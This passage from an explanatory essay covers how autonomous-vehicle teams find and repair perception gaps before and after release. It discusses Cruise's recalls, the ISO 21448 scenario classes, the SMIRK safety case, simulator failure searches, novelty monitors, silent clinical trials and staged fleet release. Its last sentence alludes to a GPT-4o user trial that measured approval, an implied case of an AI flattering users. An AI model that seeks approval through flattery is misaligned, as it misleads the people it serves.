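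Cruise finished its investigation, which included evaluating the update, only on 29 March, when every car had already been running the new software for four days. Cruise did not publish what it changed. Two days is hardly enough time to record and label hundreds of bending buses, retrain a model and repeat a full set of system tests, so the engineers probably changed a rule, returned to older code or already had suitable data. A team that has no recordings of children in fog cannot fix a gap that fast, because it must collect the data first.

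Fast distribution also reduces the harm done while a repair is being delivered to the cars. Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week in 2025. Suppose a fleet that size had a fault that caused a serious collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If owners had to bring their cars to a garage and the recall took 26 weeks, the fleet could drive up to 52 million more miles, with an expected 0.5 to 5 further collisions. A remote update that takes a day reduces this to between about 0.003 and 0.03. But the company first has to understand the fault. During a three-week review like Cruise's, the same fleet would drive six million miles, with an expected 0.06 to 0.6 collisions, unless the company parked it and lost three weeks of service.

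After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's cars were off the road for months, but distributing the software fix was not the cause. NHTSA recorded that Cruise had sent the fix over the air to its supervised cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. The supervised cars also stopped running soon afterwards. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed that August, dates the restart of supervised driving to 14 May 2024, more than seven months after the crash and more than six after the new software was ready.

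The August filing recalled 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly, and a driver following closely could run into them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the same problem states that NHTSA began investigating hard braking in December 2022, 20 months earlier. Sending software to the cars can account for very little of those 20 months.

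## How much can be found before release

A company avoids most of these costs if it finds the missing situation before release. Its engineers can analyse hazards on paper, search a simulator for failures, add a monitor to the detector, or run the finished system without letting it act. But each method starts from something people have chosen, such as a list of conditions or a set of images, so it may miss what they left out.

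### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a car works as built, and leaves malfunctions to the older ISO 26262. One cause it covers is an "insufficiency of specification". A 2021 draft of the same title defines this as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour under certain triggering conditions. Its example is a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in the specification. The draft adds that such an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

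The standard divides scenarios, which are usage situations that unfold over time, into four classes according to whether the team knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). The table applies these classes to the braking car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops | An adult crosses in thick fog, and the team has seen the detector miss people there |
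| Unknown | Someone crosses carrying a ladder, which nobody considered, and the car stops | A child crosses, which nobody considered, and the car drives on |

In the standard's 2019 version, as described in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), an unknown hazard is classed as known once it is identified and as safe once it is mitigated.

A team can assess the risk of each known scenario directly. For unknown scenarios, it has to show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). Encounter probability limits this testing too, since a rare situation may not occur in a million test miles.

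The same paper notes that the size of each class represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Suppose 100 unknown hazardous scenarios remain, and one occurs every 2 million miles while the other 99 each occur every billion miles. A team that finds and fixes those 99 removes 99 percent of the scenarios but only about a sixth of the hazardous encounters.

The classification helps a team remember that finishing a list doesn't make it complete, but it doesn't help them work out what belongs in the unknown row. To fill that row, engineers often begin with a hazard analysis, working backwards from a harm to its possible causes. If the harm is a car hitting a person, someone may suggest that the person was too small for the detector to find. This can show the team that requirements describing only adults have left out children, but the analysis is still limited to causes the participants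 think of.

A scenario catalogue starts from the operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies suggest dividing the domain into an exhaustive set of scenarios and specifying, for each one, how much data the component needs and how accurate it must be. Training then can't improve average performance by doing worse on a rare scenario, if the catalogue includes it. They expect such a catalogue to be easier to build for a warehouse robot than for a car, whose surroundings are much less predictable.

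### From a hazard to a test in SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian-braking system that runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They kept the ODD very small: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

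In a workshop, the team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. From these they derived 12 requirements for the learned component and 20 for its data, and made a matrix of which data requirements support which component requirements. For example, the component must identify pedestrians of any size. One supporting data requirement is that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain (ODD). The simulator includes a child pedestrian, so the team generated images of the child and reported test results for children separately. If someone later deleted those images, the matrix would show which requirements had lost support.

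The requirements for size and appearance were late additions. Reviewers from the partner organisations identified them in a formal inspection, in which each person first read the document alone, from an assigned perspective, before the group compared notes. The team also used *capture-recapture*, a method for estimating how many problems the reviewers had not found. In its simplest form, with two reviewers,

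N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems that each reviewer found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimate is 30. The two have found 25 different problems, so about five should remain. But the formula assumes that they find problems independently. If both picture only adults, the missing children add nothing to any of the three counts and the estimate is still 30.

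The matrix also depends on what the team means by "every type of pedestrian". Borg and colleagues took the types from the simulator's catalogue of figures, not from traffic observations or accident statistics. This gave them six adults in casual or business clothes, one boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, and one male construction worker. The data and tests therefore include no girls or people in wheelchairs, although no link in the matrix is missing. Other exclusions were deliberate. For instance, the requirements cover only upright pedestrians, which excludes someone lying on the road, like the woman in front of the Cruise car.

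The team's data split also tested what happens when training omits children. The team trained the detector from scratch on three adult figures and saved the child, the construction worker and one of the women for the final test. The complete system, including a monitor, still detected the child in 99.4 percent of the images within 80 metres, the distance the requirements cover. Beyond that distance, it missed the child in 24 percent of the images, which Borg and colleagues attribute to the small number of pixels.

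A detector trained only on adults can therefore find a child, at least in easy conditions. The test used a single figure in a nearly empty simulated landscape, and real children and streets vary far more.

For the system test, the researchers identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian type, distance, speed and other factors. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. Testing pairs requires far fewer runs, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when the pedestrian is a child, is running and is far away.

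### Searching a simulator for failures

Bennaceur and colleagues looked for failures more actively, using a method called REAL that treats each failure in simulation as evidence that a requirement, a domain assumption or the system itself needs to change. They tested it on a simulated braking car whose only learned component was a pedestrian detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

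The researchers first write a grammar, a set of rules for which people, surroundings and actions the software may combine into a scenario. An evolutionary algorithm then generates scenarios and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily. A failure counts only if the scenario is plausible and lies within the ODD. For example, the researchers accepted failures in the simulator's 50 percent fog, but took extreme fog as a sign that the ODD needed clearer limits.

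They ran five experiments, each varying some factors and holding others constant.

| Experiment | What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pedestrian type, clothing, direction and location | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Size | Adult or child | Not given | Children consistently missed; adults detected more steadily |
| Distance and direction | Long or short distance, crossing from left or right | 15 for each of four combinations and each pedestrian type, 120 in all | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
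| Clothing | Brightness and contrast | 15 for each pedestrian type | Adults mostly detected, but late braking in at least one case of bright clothing; children still unreliable |
| Fog | Adult or child in 50 percent fog | 5 for each pedestrian type | Children consistently missed; adults sometimes detected late |

"Missed" here includes cases in which the detector found a child but was not confident enough to trigger the brakes.

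The experiments do not show that a lack of children in the training data caused these failures. COCO's photographs include children, and the detector was unreliable even for adults in the baseline runs. The failures could also be due to a child's small size in the image or to the difference between photographs and simulated figures.

The search also found failures only among the factors that the researchers had listed. It could reveal that the car fails to brake for children only because "child" was already an option in their scenarios. They would have to extend the grammar to find failures involving a dog, a person who falls over or a pedestrian interacting with a cyclist. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search is complete, and they expect the list to grow as failures raise new questions. This happened once during the experiments, when a failure with an adult at short distance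 suggested that a cluttered background might matter and led them to examine how clearly a pedestrian stands out.

### Which repairs worked

The researchers then compared five ways of repairing the braking car.

| Repair | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | A bigger version of the same detector | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking still too late at short distance |
| 1,000 added examples | Further training on simulated child pedestrians | Collisions in the failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50 percent fog up from 0% to 100% |
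| 50 added examples | Further training on failures marked by hand | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and fog remained |
| Cautious braking | Partial braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |
| Revised requirements | Explicit limits for visibility, detection time and confidence | Clearer guarantees, with no change to the detector |

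Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. But at 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Unless the delay built up over many images, something else probably contributed.

The 1,000 examples worked best, and the failure of the 50 suggests that adding a handful of recorded mistakes may not be enough. However, the 1,000 came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, so the detector may have learned what simulated people look like in general. If so, real images of children would help a real car less. The result also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that a repair requires changes at several levels, because new data alone eliminated the collisions in these scenarios.

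Cautious braking needed no retraining, but its 8 percent collision rate is uncertain. With two collisions in 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. Cautious braking also doesn't help when the detector misses a child completely, and it may cause unnecessary braking. An earlier change to the model and its thresholds had reduced missed children but caused unnecessary braking. The researchers give no count of unnecessary stops for cautious braking, which is a serious omission given Cruise's recall over unexpected braking.

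All these results come from a simulator, and the study involved no practitioners and did not compare its method with another. It shows that a team can find and repair a listed weakness before release, but cannot show how many weaknesses would remain in a real car.

### Monitors and novelty detection

A runtime monitor works during use, so it might catch a situation that every earlier check missed. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a monitor has to do more than detect a problem, because the system also needs a safe response.

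SMIRK's monitor is a novelty detector based on an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The network learns from the training images, so it should reconstruct familiar things well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

e = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

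Here x₁ is the first value in the original image, x̂₁ is the corresponding value in the reconstruction, and n is the number of values. If e exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. The team chose this response so that SMIRK would not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

In the final test, the monitor reduced false detections within 80 metres from 0.21 to 0.015 percent of images, below the 0.1 percent limit. But it raised the rate of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. The requirements allowed up to 7 percent, so SMIRK still passed.

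Most of the additional misses involved the construction worker figure. Across all distances, the monitor rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, and 2,546 of them showed this figure. The monitor had detected something new, but the system was programmed to keep driving when that happened. The National Academies recommend instead giving a very wide margin to any novel object that might move.

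The monitor rejected only 203 of more than 63,000 correct detections of the child, although the training data contained no children either. One reason may be that the software stretches each figure to a standard shape before passing it to the monitor, which removes most of the information about height. The low rejection rate was safer for the child in this case, because a rejection would have prevented braking. In a car that slows down for anything unfamiliar, the same monitor would have given the child almost no extra protection.

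Even a perfect novelty detector would not catch every error. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. A person detector trained on summer images may still find someone in a winter coat, and it may miss someone dressed exactly like the people in those images. They therefore recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong outputs.

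*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns the conditions in which a detector tends to make mistakes. The monitor groups images by weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, and calculates how often the detector was wrong in each group. It can then warn that the detector is unreliable in, say, rain at night. A monitor that warns too often keeps the car from completing its journey, so the paper measures both safety and availability. It reports a larger gain in safety than existing monitors achieved on the same data, while the system stayed available. But if nobody has listed pedestrian height as a condition, an image of a child on a city street on a clear day falls into a group that the monitor rates as reliable.

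The National Academies observe that testing a novelty detector involves a paradox, because engineers who collect examples of something new will usually want to train on them, and then the examples are no longer new. Engineers can instead list ways in which the surroundings may vary, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, and generate data that varies in those ways. They can also train the detector on more and more known novelties, measure how its errors decline on known novelties held back from training, and extrapolate the curve.

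The extrapolation still assumes that future novelties resemble the known ones. Nobody can check this before deployment, just as nobody can check whether a novelty detector's training data is varied enough. The National Academies extend that finding about training data to the detectors that determine whether a car has left its operational design domain (ODD).

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, a system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Since the inputs are live, nobody has to list in advance how conditions differ from those in training. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials in health care because they show how a model behaves under those different conditions without affecting treatment.

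*The silent trial* reports on a model for identifying obstructed kidneys. Its developers had 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients and held back a random 20 percent for testing. On these, the model reached an AUC of 0.90 and found 92 percent of the obstructed kidneys. When they then ran it silently on 523 more kidneys, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model labelled every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. Because the trial was silent, these false alarms did not affect anyone's care.

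Obstruction affected 26 percent of kidneys in the trial, compared with 11 percent in the original data. That alone would not lower the AUC, which does not depend on how common the condition is, so the patients or their images must have differed in some other way too. The developers used the trial to investigate such differences and improve the model, and ran a second silent trial.

Some changes appear only over a longer period. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which hospital patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUC was 0.61 over 5,882 appointments, compared with 0.65 on earlier data. The mix of appointments had shifted, and prostate scans rose from 2 or 3 percent in the training years to 5 percent during the test. A trial of a few weeks might have shown little of this.

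A carmaker could run a similar trial by having people drive while the software records when it would have braked. If a driver brakes for a child and the software would not have, the disagreement exposes the gap even though nobody had put children on a list. The driver's braking is an independent check, which the detector's own log doesn't provide.

However, a silent system does not control the car, so the trial cannot show how its small steering errors would add up or how other people would respond to it. The trial also has to last long enough to include the rare situation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials in health care vary widely and have no formal guidance.

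### Staged release

A *staged release* gives a system more users or more authority step by step, with a review before each extension. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes the start of one in Britain's National Health Service. The hospital trust first ran the X-ray system in shadow mode, also called a silent trial, with its results hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. Staff later reviewed the outputs and used them to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case. At this stage, neither an error by the system nor a radiologist's excessive trust in it could delay a patient's care.

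Once a system starts to act, releasing it to a small fleet first limits how often a fault can repeat before the company responds. Suppose each car drives 8,000 miles a year and meets an overlooked situation once every 2 million miles. After the first encounter, the company needs three months to understand the problem and stop the cars. In those three months, a fleet of 1,000 would meet the situation again about once on average, while a fleet of 50 would have about a 5 percent chance of meeting it again.

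But the fleet of 50 would take five years on average to first meet the situation, compared with three months for the fleet of 1,000. Few companies would wait that long before expanding, so a small first stage mainly reveals gaps that involve more common situations. For example, if a situation arises every 20,000 miles, 50 cars will meet it about 20 times in a year.

A staged release also fails if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when its small user trial of GPT-4o recorded approval.
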